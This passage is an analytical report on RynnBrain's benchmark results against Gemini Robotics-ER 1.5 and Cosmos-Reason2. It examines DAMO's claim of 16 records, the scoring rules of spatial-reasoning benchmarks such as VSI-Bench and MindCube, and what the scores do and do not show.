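# RynnBrain's benchmark results against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and Cosmos-Reason2

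## The three models and what they are built to do

RynnBrain is a family of open AI models designed to interpret a robot's camera images and work out what the robot should do next. DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba, released it on 10 February 2026, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026). DAMO said RynnBrain set records on 16 public benchmarks, ahead of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2.

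All three are vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. A chatbot built on such a model may only need to describe a kitchen, but a robot also needs to locate the cupboard handle in the picture, keep track of what was on the counter a few minutes ago and work out which step comes next. Vision-language models trained for this work are called embodied reasoning models.

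### From camera image to plan

An embodied reasoning model receives images or video and an instruction. It returns text, such as an answer or a list of steps. It also returns image coordinates that mark a point, a box around an object, or a series of points for a hand to follow. Linking words to places in this way is called grounding.

An embodied reasoning model doesn't move a robot directly. Another system turns its output into motion, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which also takes in images and instructions but outputs motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google's current VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how the high-level model talks with people and plans the steps, then hands the motor work to whatever VLA the developer has connected. Tests that compare embodied reasoning models therefore mostly score written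 answers rather than a robot's movements.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put a cup back where it was. The cup is now in the sink among other dishes. The shelf it came from is behind the robot and appears only in video from ten minutes earlier.

The model has to pick out the right cup in the current image, then find the moment in the earlier video when the cup was still on the shelf. RynnBrain's "memory" is the earlier video, supplied with the question as a sequence of frames. Dang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *RynnBrain*, the model's technical report, that it answers with the number of a key frame and a position within that frame. For one version of the model, they sampled two frames a second, up to 2,048 frames, or about 17 minutes of video.

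Next, the robot needs a box around the cup, a point on its handle, and the exact patch of free shelf where the cup belongs. The handle is an affordance, meaning a part of an object that one can act on. The patch of shelf is a different kind of target because it has no object to recognise. All of these are positions in a flat image, but Byrne and Xia (2025) note in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* that a developer can combine such points with the robot's 3D sensors to get a position in the room.

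Last, the model must put the steps in order: take the cup by the handle, turn to the shelf, set the cup down. Dang and colleagues argue that plans written only in words tend to stop matching the physical scene. "Put the cup on the shelf" does not tell the motor system which shelf to use or where on it to place the cup, so RynnBrain can attach coordinates to each step. A person or system must also check that the cup ended up in the right place. Graesser and Xu (2026) call this success detection in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* and treat it as the basis for deciding whether to retry or move on.

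To illustrate RynnBrain's memory, DAMO gives the example of a robot that interrupts one task to do another and then resumes the first where it stopped (reported in Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*).

A robot whose model scores well on separate tests may still often fail to return the cup, because a real errand needs all of these abilities in a row and a benchmark usually tests only one or two. If a model were right 80% of the time at each of four steps, and its errors were independent, it would complete the errand only about 41% of the time.

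### RynnBrain, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and Cosmos-Reason2

RynnBrain's general model comes in three sizes. The 2B and 8B versions have roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and use all of them for every token, a small piece of text or image such as part of a word. The largest, 30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, in this case about 3 billion of 30 billion. It needs as much memory as any 30-billion-parameter model but does far less computing per token, so total parameter count is a poor guide to whether it runs faster than the 8B version.

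DAMO built each RynnBrain model by further training a base model, the same-sized version of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's general vision-language model. It also made post-trained variants, each trained further for one job: RynnBrain-Nav for navigation, RynnBrain-Plan for planning how to handle objects, and RynnBrain-CoP for spatial reasoning in which the model marks places as it works through a problem. A fourth variant, RynnBrain-VLA, outputs robot actions, so the family includes models for both reasoning and motor control. The weights (the trained parameters) are open, so anyone with the hardware can run the models and repeat DAMO's tests. Crystal Liu, writing for Alibaba's news site Alizila, directs developers to Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope for the models.

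Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a closed model that Google released as a preview on 25 September 2025. Developers use the Gemini API or Google AI Studio to send images and text to Google's servers, and get text back. Byrne and Xia give no parameter count, but they compare the model's speed to a Gemini Flash model's, Google's faster line. It can call outside tools such as Google Search, a robot's control software or a VLA. In Byrne and Xia's example of sorting rubbish, the robot first has to look up the local recycling rules.

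Developers can also set how much text Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 generates as reasoning before it answers. Byrne and Xia report that performance rises with this "thinking budget", and that simple tasks such as detecting an object need very little of it while complex ones gain more. The model's score on the same test can therefore vary with the budget the tester chooses, which matters when comparing it with other models.

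Cosmos-Reason2 is NVIDIA's model, and its weights are also open, under a licence that permits commercial use. Its Hugging Face page, NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-8B*, lists two versions, 2B and 8B. The 8B version has 8.77 billion parameters and is based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The 2B version is based on Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*. NVIDIA put the models on GitHub on 19 December 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-32B*, a 32B version followed on 29 April 2026, too late to be included in DAMO's February comparison.

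RynnBrain and Cosmos-Reason2 both come in 2B and 8B versions, and at each size both companies started with the same Alibaba model and trained it further. A gap between their scores at the same size must therefore come from that further training or from how the tester ran them. Google keeps the size and training of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 private, so a gap between its scores and theirs is much harder to explain.

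The two companies also designed their models for different jobs. NVIDIA offers Cosmos-Reason2 for robots and self-driving cars, for analysing video from city and industrial cameras, and for sorting and labelling training data. In NVIDIA's April 2026 figures, the 8B version scored 21 points above its base model on driving tests and 27 points above it on a warehouse test, but only 4 points above it on robotics tests. NVIDIA says it added driving and other training data in March, so these figures may describe a later version than the one DAMO tested. Still, they suggest that much of NVIDIA's effort went into abilities that a comparison of household and workshop robots would barely measure.

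All three models in the February 2026 comparison now have successors. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced DAMO's next model family in July 2026. Google followed ER 1.5 with ER 1.6 in April and ER 2 in July. NVIDIA (2026) launched Cosmos 3 in June, a single model that also generates video and robot actions.

### How RynnBrain writes a location

RynnBrain gives every position as whole numbers from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. In a photograph 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, a cup handle 1,440 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top is at (750, 500), because it is three quarters of the way across and halfway down. One step on this scale is about two pixels across and one pixel down, which is fine enough for a handle. The model describes a box with four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners. It describes a trajectory, the path along which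 a hand or object should move, with up to ten points in order. For video, it adds the frame number.

Google's model works on the same scale, but Byrne and Xia show prompts that specify the vertical coordinate first, so the same handle would be (500, 750). A scoring program used for both models has to account for the different order, or it will place correct answers in the wrong part of the picture.

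Each coordinate is a token for RynnBrain, so the model produces a location by the same mechanism as a sentence, one token after another. In training, DAMO minimised the usual loss for language models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, V)$$

Here V is the image or video, y_i is the i-th token of the correct answer, y_<i is the tokens before it, and N is the length of the answer. The loss falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability, but it doesn't account for how close a wrong number is to the right one. If the right number is 750, the loss is the same whether the model puts its probability on 751 or on 100. For RynnBrain-CoP, DAMO added a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the reward for paths and affordance points decreases with distance from the correct answer.

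The main training used 19.89 million samples, which the report's introduction rounds up to more than 20 million. A sample is typically an image or video with a question or instruction and the correct answer. The samples break down by purpose as follows.

| Purpose | Samples (millions) | What the samples cover |
|---|---|---|
| General image and video understanding | 4.80 | Broad material that keeps the base model's general abilities |
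| Understanding a scene | 7.67 | Objects, spatial relations, counting, reading text, tasks in first-person video |
| Locating things | 7.26 | Objects, free areas, affordances, trajectories, grasps |
| Planning | 0.16 | Steps for handling objects |

Planning makes up less than 1% of the total, although it is one of the four abilities DAMO advertises. Most of the total covers understanding scenes and marking places in them.

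Much of the data comes from public collections, some of which resemble the tests. DAMO made the rest with a mixture of software and human checking. For questions about distance and height, programs rebuilt indoor scenes in three dimensions from ordinary images and video, worked out the measurements and filled them into question templates. This gave about 1.1 million samples. For questions about signs and labels, people transcribed the text in 85,324 video clips, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote some 256,000 questions of the sort a person might ask while doing a task. The templates produced another 722,000. (First-person, or egocentric, video is video from a camera that a person wears or a robot carries.)

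### Benchmarks, accuracy and guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule, used to compare models on the same test. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Reporting it to a decimal place overstates its precision. On a test of 400 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way, because another 400 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result.

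On multiple-choice tests, some of the score is luck. Random picking gets 25% right when there are four options and 50% when there are two, and this figure is the guessing rate. An accuracy of 40% is better than chance in the four-option case and worse than chance in the two-option case. A rough correction is to suppose that a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among n options. Its score s is then

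$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

With four options, a score of 40% corresponds to k = 20%, and a score of 70% to k = 60%, so k triples even though the score less than doubles. The correction is crude because a model may rule out one or two options before it guesses, or find the answer in the wording of the question without using the image.

Questions answered with a distance in metres or a point in an image have no such fixed rate. Their scoring rules often give credit for a close answer or for a point inside a marked region. A 40 on one of these tests is hardly comparable to a 40 on a multiple-choice test, and an average over both is hard to interpret.

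"State of the art" means the best known result on a benchmark at the time, so the label depends on the date, the benchmarks chosen and the models compared. Byrne and Xia applied it to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 in September 2025 for its results on academic tests and Google's internal ones. Liu applied it to RynnBrain in February 2026 for its results on tests of embodied cognition, localisation and visual understanding. Both claims could be true, because they refer to different months and at least partly different tests.

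## The claim of 16 records and the tables behind it

The number 16 comes from DAMO's Chinese announcement of 10 February 2026. Huanqiu's *DAMO Academy Open-Sources Embodied Brain Model RynnBrain* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, carries the announcement at length. It says RynnBrain set records on 16 open-source leaderboards for embodied AI and "surpassed" both Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and Cosmos-Reason2. The article says the abilities tested include perceiving the surroundings and reasoning about objects, answering questions about first-person video, spatial reasoning and predicting trajectories, but it names none of the 16 benchmarks.

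Alibaba's English statement is weaker. Liu gave no number of records and called RynnBrain's performance "competitive with" that of the two rivals, which could be true even if RynnBrain lost to them on half the tests. The word "surpassed" allows for far fewer losses. Alibaba doesn't explain the difference in either statement.

The press coverage adds no evidence of its own, and the articles word the claim slightly differently. Huang (2026), in *Alibaba's move this time focuses on embodied intelligence*, wrote of records in "16 key tasks". Zhang wrote that RynnBrain achieved leading results across multiple tasks in 16 benchmarks, which could mean fewer than 16 records. TMTPost's *Alibaba Unveils Embodied Intelligence Foundation Model RynnBrain, Open-Sources Seven Other Models* (2026) mentions only Google's model as a rival, while Techzine's *Alibaba launches open source AI model RynnBrain for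 robotics* mentions both rivals but leaves out the number 16. Wallstreetcn's *Evaluation surpasses Google and NVIDIA! Alibaba releases RynnBrain robot large model* (2026) is the most careful about the source, attributing the results to test data that Alibaba released.

DAMO itself compiled the comparison tables in its technical report, running some of the rival models and taking other scores from elsewhere. The word "leaderboard" is therefore slightly misleading, since it usually means a public ranking that a benchmark's makers maintain.

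DAMO's own pages don't list the 16 benchmarks in their text. The model card for RynnBrain-8B, which dates the release of the weights to 2 February, gives the main results as a single image. The project page has four images, covering the 2B and 8B models, the 30B model, planning and navigation. In the technical report, dated 17 February, Dang and colleagues count 20 embodied benchmarks and 8 general ones but don't say which 16 the announcement referred to. Anyone who wants to check the claim has to work backwards from the report's tables.

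### Two tables, and no Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5

The report has one main table for models up to 8B and another for larger models. Both cover the same 28 benchmarks.

The table for models up to 8B compares RynnBrain-2B and RynnBrain-8B with five other models. Two are Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, RynnBrain-8B's base model. The other three, MiMo-Embodied 7B, RoboBrain 2.0 7B and Pelican-VL 7B, are specialised embodied models from Chinese teams.

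The table for larger models compares RynnBrain-30B-A3B with six rivals: RoboBrain 2.0 32B, Pelican-VL 72B, Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B, and three closed general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, so calling them "larger" is an assumption.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is in neither table, so the half of the claim about Google has no scores behind it, while NVIDIA's model has a full column. DAMO may have had scores for Google's model and left them out, but readers of the February report can't check them.

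The Gemini 3 Pro column can't substitute for ER 1.5 results, even though Google made both models. Gemini 3 Pro is a general model, while Google built ER 1.5 for robots. According to Huanqiu, DAMO's announcement also treated them as separate rivals, comparing RynnBrain's records with ER 1.5 and RynnBrain's planning model with Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro and ER 1.5 also score differently, and neither is consistently ahead. In a table that Li and colleagues published in July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was about 16 points ahead of ER 1.5 on ERQA, a test of reasoning about robot scenes, and about 10 points behind it on RoboSpatial, a test of spatial relations. A win or loss against one model is therefore poor evidence of how RynnBrain compares with the other. The table's ER 1.5 column was blank for all six of DAMO's own benchmarks, so if any of those were among the 16, DAMO had still not published a score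 showing that RynnBrain beat ER 1.5 there.

### Counting the leads on 20 embodied benchmarks

DAMO made six of the 20 embodied benchmarks, the ones whose names begin with "RynnBrain", and other groups made the remaining 14. The table below shows what each benchmark tests and how RynnBrain placed. "Leads" means RynnBrain beat every rival in its size group. Otherwise, the entry names the rival with the best score.

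| Benchmark | What it tests | RynnBrain-8B, models up to 8B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Distance, size and layout in indoor video | Leads | Leads |
| MMSI | Spatial relations across several images | Leads | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |
| ERQA | Mixed reasoning about robot scenes | Level with MiMo-Embodied | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |
| RoboSpatial | Where things are and where they would fit | Leads | Behind RoboBrain 2.0 |
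| EgoTaskQA | Actions, causes and goals in first-person video | Leads | Leads |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | Using text seen in first-person video | Behind Qwen3-VL | Behind GPT-5.2 |
| Open-X VQA | Questions about robots handling objects | Leads | Leads |
| QAEgo4D | Recalling events from first-person video | Behind Cosmos-Reason2 | Level with Qwen3-VL |
| MindCube | Working out a scene from a few viewpoints | Leads | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |
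| RynnBrain-Object | Properties and number of marked objects | Leads | Leads |
| RynnBrain-Spatial | Distance, direction and movement in home video | Leads | Leads |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a place described in words | Leads | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | Marking the part of an object to act on | Leads | Behind Qwen3-VL |
| ShareRobot-Trajectory | Tracing a path for a movement | Leads | Behind RoboBrain 2.0 |
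| Cornell-Grasp | Placing a gripper on an object | Leads | Leads |
| VMRD-Grasp | Placing a gripper where objects are piled together | Leads | Leads |
| RynnBrain-Grounding | Choosing a key frame and boxing an object | Leads | Leads |
| RynnBrain-Area | Choosing a key frame and marking an area | Leads | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | Choosing a key frame and marking where to act | Leads | Leads |
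| RynnBrain-Trajectory | Choosing a key frame and tracing a path | Leads | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |

RynnBrain-8B leads other models of up to 8B parameters on 17 of the 20 benchmarks, ties on one and trails on two. It leads on all six of DAMO's own benchmarks and on 11 of the 14 from elsewhere. The 2B version beats all five rivals, each at least three times as large, on 14 of the 20.

The larger model, RynnBrain-30B-A3B, is compared with stronger rivals. It leads outright on 9 benchmarks, ties on one and trails on 10, and Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on six of those 10. Counting outright leads is a demanding measure, though, because a model loses the lead if even one rival matches or beats it. Compared with one rival at a time, RynnBrain-30B-A3B scores higher than GPT-5.2 on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18 and Gemini 3 Pro on 12.

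These comparisons also support the announcement's claim that the 30B model outperforms a 72B model while using only 3 billion parameters at a time. The only 72B model in the table is Pelican-VL, and RynnBrain beats it on 19 of the 20 embodied benchmarks.

A record ordinarily means beating every other model, whatever its size. By that standard, RynnBrain leads on 10 benchmarks when the best score from its three general models is compared with every rival in both tables. The 30B model accounts for nine of these leads. The tenth is on RoboSpatial, where the 8B model outscored the 30B and narrowly beat RoboBrain 2.0 32B.

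Four of the 10 are DAMO's own tests. On three of the other six, RoboSpatial, Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp, RynnBrain leads by less than one point, so a slightly different set of questions might reverse the order. It has clear leads of between 6 and 11 points on the remaining three, VSI-Bench, EgoTaskQA and Open-X VQA. DAMO's training data included material from the same collections as the last two, so some of the margin on those may come from training on similar questions.

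The result against Cosmos-Reason2 is much more one-sided. RynnBrain-8B beats Cosmos-Reason2-8B on 19 of the 20 embodied benchmarks, losing only on QAEgo4D. Leaving out DAMO's own tests, it wins 13 of 14. Four of the 19 wins are very narrow, by less than a point on ERQA, VMRD-Grasp and RynnBrain-Trajectory, and by 0.01 on ShareRobot-Trajectory, which measures an error distance. But RynnBrain-2B also beats Cosmos-Reason2-8B on 17 of the 20, which would be hard to explain by luck on a few questions. "Surpassed" is therefore a fair word for the Cosmos-Reason2 result, provided that DAMO, which produced most of that model's scores itself, ran it properly.

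### The eight general benchmarks

The remaining eight benchmarks have little to do with robots. They test whether RynnBrain kept its base model's general abilities. Further training on narrow material can make a model worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. DAMO included general material in the training data to limit this.

Five of the tests use still images and three use video. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

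| Benchmark | Material | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | School science diagrams | 86.3 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 86.5 | 84.3 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 83.7 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 96.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.0 |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 83.4 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 82.0 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday photographs | 67.3 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
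| MVBench | Short videos | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| EgoSchema | Longer first-person videos | 69.7 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| VideoMME | Varied videos, without subtitles | 70.7 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 74.5 |

RynnBrain-8B beats Cosmos-Reason2-8B on six of the eight tests and loses on RealWorldQA and VideoMME. It beats its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on three, ties on one and loses on four. The simple average over the eight tests is 78.7 for RynnBrain-8B and 79.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so DAMO's further training lowered the model's overall performance only slightly.

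The losses aren't evenly spread. Both RynnBrain models score about 4 points below their base models on RealWorldQA, a test of simple questions about ordinary physical scenes. At 30B, RynnBrain beats its base model in all four tests of diagrams, charts and documents but falls behind it in all three video tests. The video results are odd because RynnBrain's main selling point is its memory of first-person video, yet RynnBrain-30B-A3B loses almost 4 points on EgoSchema, which consists of first-person video. One possible explanation, which the scores alone can't confirm, is that DAMO trained the model heavily on finding and marking particular things in a video, while these tests measure understanding of what a video is about as a whole.

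The general benchmarks also help show what DAMO means by a record. Dang and colleagues describe RynnBrain's results on AI2D, MVBench and InfoVQA as state of the art, which is true only among the models up to 8B. In the table for larger models, Gemini 3 Pro scores 98.7 on AI2D, more than 12 points above RynnBrain-8B, and other models beat RynnBrain on MVBench and InfoVQA. DAMO evidently used "state of the art" here to mean the best result among models of similar size. If it counted the 16 records the same way, the number is less surprising.

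### Which 16?

The simplest guess is that the 16 are the 14 embodied benchmarks made by other groups plus two navigation benchmarks, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, in which a simulated robot follows written directions through a building. Dang and colleagues report the navigation results separately, for RynnBrain-Nav, and describe them as state of the art on both benchmarks. Leaving out DAMO's own tests, as this count does, would be a natural choice for a claim about records.

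This guess has two problems. No RynnBrain model has the top EgoTextVQA score in either table, and the base model scores higher than the RynnBrain model trained from it at both 8B and 30B. The announcement also describes navigation as a task developers can train RynnBrain further to do, and doesn't list it among the abilities the 16 benchmarks test, though that list ends in "etc."

The guess holds only if "record" means beating other specialised embodied models in the same size group, leaving out general models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro. RynnBrain-8B then leads on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, including EgoTextVQA. On the other two, ERQA and QAEgo4D, RynnBrain-30B-A3B beats both specialised models in its table, RoboBrain 2.0 32B and Pelican-VL 72B. All 14 therefore count as records in this sense, and navigation brings the total to 16. This meaning also fits the technical report's introduction,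 where Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain surpasses all existing "embodied brain models" at comparable speed.

That is still a reconstruction, and it depends on choosing the more favourable table for each benchmark. Other lists are possible. Some of DAMO's own six tests might count as "open-source" benchmarks, since DAMO released them openly. RynnBrain-8B leads its size group on 17 benchmarks, only one more than the claimed 16. DAMO could also have added or dropped tests in the week between the announcement and the technical report.

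None of these lists would contain 16 records in the strict sense. RynnBrain beats every rival in both tables on 10 embodied benchmarks, and the two navigation tests would bring the total to 12.

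## Questions about distance, direction and layout

Five of the 14 embodied benchmarks that DAMO took from other groups mainly test whether a model can judge how far apart things are, which way they lie, what would fit where, and what is just out of view. RynnBrain-8B beats Cosmos-Reason2-8B on all five, by margins ranging from less than one point to more than 17.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-2B | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Score without looking | People |
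|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 70.5 | 71.0 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 34 | 79 |
| MMSI-Bench | 34.1 | 39.6 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 25 | 97 |
| ERQA | 42.3 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 25 with four options | none given |
| RoboSpatial | 65.7 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 50 on yes/no questions, near 0 on points | none given |
| MindCube | 50.1 | 56.6 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 32 | 95 |

All five Cosmos-Reason2 scores come from DAMO's own runs. "Score without looking" is what a model would get by guessing or, on VSI-Bench, by always giving the most common answer.

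DAMO and NVIDIA both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, so that model's column matters as much as the Cosmos one. DAMO's further training added 10 to 21 points on four of the tests and only 2 on ERQA. NVIDIA's added 1 to 8 points on four tests, but Cosmos-Reason2 scored almost 7 points below the base model on VSI-Bench. That drop accounts for more than a third of RynnBrain's lead over Cosmos-Reason2 on that test.

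### Measuring a room from video

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions of eight kinds about 288 videos of real indoor spaces such as homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from collections of 3D scans, so software could read sizes and positions off the scans and fill them into question templates. People then checked the results.

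In three kinds of question, the model measures the longest side of an object, the distance between two objects, or the floor area of the room. In the four kinds about arrangement, it counts objects, picks which of several objects is closest to another, works out a direction, or fills in the missing turns of a route. The last kind is about the order in which objects first appear in the video.

For one video, the correct answers are 1.8 metres for the distance from the kettle to the suitcase, 282 centimetres for the length of the sofa and 54.1 square metres for the area of the room. A direction question about the same room asks the model to imagine standing by the sofa, facing the suitcase, and say whether the microwave is to the front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right. The video may not include a frame that shows this view.

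Directions, routes, nearest objects and order of appearance are multiple-choice questions, and the score on them is plain accuracy. That rule would be useless for a distance in metres, since hardly anyone would hit 1.8 exactly. For numerical answers, including counts, Jihan Yang and colleagues devised mean relative accuracy (MRA), which gives partial credit for a close answer:

$$\mathrm{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in C} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right), \qquad C = \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \dots,\, 0.95\}$$

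Here y is the true value, ŷ is the model's answer, and 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the relative error. Each θ is one of ten thresholds, from lenient to strict, and the score is the share of thresholds that the answer passes.

Suppose the true distance is 3.5 metres and the model answers 3.0. The error is 0.5 metres, or 14.3% of the true distance.

| Threshold θ | Error must be below | In metres | Answer of 3.0 m |
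|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.750 | passes |
| 0.55 | 45% | 1.575 | passes |
| 0.60 | 40% | 1.400 | passes |
| 0.65 | 35% | 1.225 | passes |
| 0.70 | 30% | 1.050 | passes |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.875 | passes |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.700 | passes |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.525 | passes |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.350 | fails |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.175 | fails |

An answer that passes eight of the ten thresholds scores 0.8. A model whose answers were always off by the same proportion as this one would score 80% on the measurement questions without giving a single correct number, so RynnBrain-8B's 71.0 doesn't mean that it answered 71% of the questions correctly.

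The rule divides the error by the true value, so it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates of the same ratio. Counting two chairs when there are three is a 33% error and scores 0.4, while counting three when there are two is a 50% error and scores 0.

People scored 79% on a subset of 400 questions, with unlimited time and permission to rewatch the videos. They scored between 94% and 100% on the arrangement and order questions, but the measurement questions lowered their average, since few people can judge a floor area to within 5%. RynnBrain-30B-A3B scored 74.5, close to the human average, but it may have measured better than people do and judged layout worse. Dang and colleagues give only the overall score in their comparison tables, so the tables can't confirm this.

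A program that always gave the most common answer to each kind of VSI-Bench question would score the 34% shown in the first table. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that a model can learn to do considerably better than that without seeing the video. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 questions that they generated about other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates. The training raised its score from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, and by nearly as much without it, from 25.9 to 44.7.

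The model had learned which answers were likely. More than half of the correct answers to the counting questions are "2", and some objects, such as dishwashers, barely vary in size. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 2,768 of the most guessable questions, a little over half the test. On the remaining questions, the trained model scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without. This gap was larger than on the full test, so the training had also taught the model to make some use of the video.

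RynnBrain's gain of almost 11 points over Qwen3-VL-8B may come partly from knowledge of typical rooms, because DAMO's training data included material close to VSI-Bench. A robot benefits from knowing roughly how big a dishwasher is, but such knowledge doesn't help when a room is unusual. Since RynnBrain's weights are open, anyone could test this by running the model on VSI-Bench without the video and measuring how far the score falls.

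### Piecing a scene together from a few photographs

VSI-Bench gives the model a continuous video. MMSI-Bench and MindCube give it a few separate photographs, and the model has to work out how they fit together.

MMSI-Bench has 1,000 human-written questions. Six researchers in 3D vision spent more than 300 hours going through 120,000 images of indoor scenes, streets, robots at work and everyday activities (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *MMSI-Bench*). They chose sets of images and, for each set, wrote a question that no single image could answer. Most questions come with two images, and some with as many as ten. A typical problem might show two photographs of the same room and have the model use objects that appear in both to work out which way the camera turned between them. Other questions concern an object's position relative to the camera, an object's movement, or several such steps in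 a row.

Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored a little below that when the researchers withheld the images, which suggests that the wording alone rarely reveals the answer. People scored 97%. RynnBrain-8B's score of 39.6% is modest on this scale. After the rough correction for guessing, its score is about 19%, compared with 8% for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

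The gain is still notable because earlier training on spatial data had done little to raise MMSI-Bench scores. Sihan Yang and colleagues compared three models that other teams had trained on such data with the general models they were built from. Two were about one point better and one was nearly two points worse. Their explanation was that training questions built from a few templates don't prepare a model for questions that follow no template. RynnBrain-8B scores 10 points above its base model, which exceeds the margin of error of about 3 points for a test of this size. DAMO's mix of data was much larger and more varied than a few templates, though the scores can't show which part helped.

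The gain over the base model is even larger at 30B, but it is probably inflated. RynnBrain-30B-A3B scored 39.5 and its base model 21.1, which is clearly below the guessing rate and unlikely to be bad luck on 1,000 questions. The base model may have given many answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse, or it may have systematically chosen wrong options. Either way, the 18-point gain is a poor measure of what RynnBrain learned.

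MindCube's questions are about things that the current photograph doesn't show. In one example from *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), several photographs show a group of objects around a plant. From the second viewpoint, a tissue box and a bottle of hand sanitiser are hidden behind the plant. A person can still work out where they are by combining the photographs. The model must do the same and then choose an answer from a list. Some questions add an imagined movement, such as turning left and walking forward.

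MindCube has 21,154 questions on 3,268 images, in three settings. In "rotation", the camera turns on the spot. In "around", it moves round a group of objects, so that objects that were side by side are now one behind the other. In "among", it circles a central object, and each photograph shows that object in front of a different neighbour. Guessing scores 32%, because the number of options varies. Five people averaged 94.55% on MindCube-Tiny, a smaller set of 1,050 questions.

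A model can score quite differently on the two sets, and DAMO doesn't state in its tables which one it used. Rotation questions make up 5% of the full set and 19% of the small one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 93% on rotation but only 34% on "among". Based on its accuracy in each setting, GPT-5 would score about 38% overall with the full set's mix of questions and about 47% with the small set's.

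Of the five tests, RynnBrain shows its largest gain on MindCube, scoring 56.6 against 36.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Training can also raise MindCube scores substantially in other models. Wang and colleagues took a 3B model that scored 37.8% on the small set and trained it to sketch a map of the scene from above before reasoning about the answer. Adding reinforcement learning brought its score to 61.3%. Giving an untrained model a correct, finished map lowered its score to 32%, so the benefit came from learning to build and use the map.

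*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SenseNova-SI, an 8B model trained on spatial data. It scored 85.7 on MindCube, almost 30 points above RynnBrain-8B. The gaps were smaller on MMSI-Bench, where it scored 43.3 and led by about 4 points, and on VSI-Bench, where it scored 68.8 and trailed by 2. DAMO's training data included 800,000 samples under the SenseNova-SI name, so the two models partly learned from the same material. RynnBrain beats Cosmos-Reason2 on MindCube, but its score is well below what an 8B model can reach with the right training.

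### Questions written for robots

Google introduced ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on a family of robot models built on Gemini 2.0. It did so because most existing tests covered one simple skill at a time, such as recognising or counting objects. Google's researchers labelled ERQA's 400 multiple-choice questions by hand. Many images come from collections of robot data or from cameras that people wore while working. About 28% of the questions use more than one image, and these tend to be harder.

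Only some of the questions are about space. One might show a path drawn in front of a robot's gripper and require the model to predict what would happen if the gripper followed it. Others are about the state of an object, the next action in a task, or whether a task is going well. The score is the share of correct answers.

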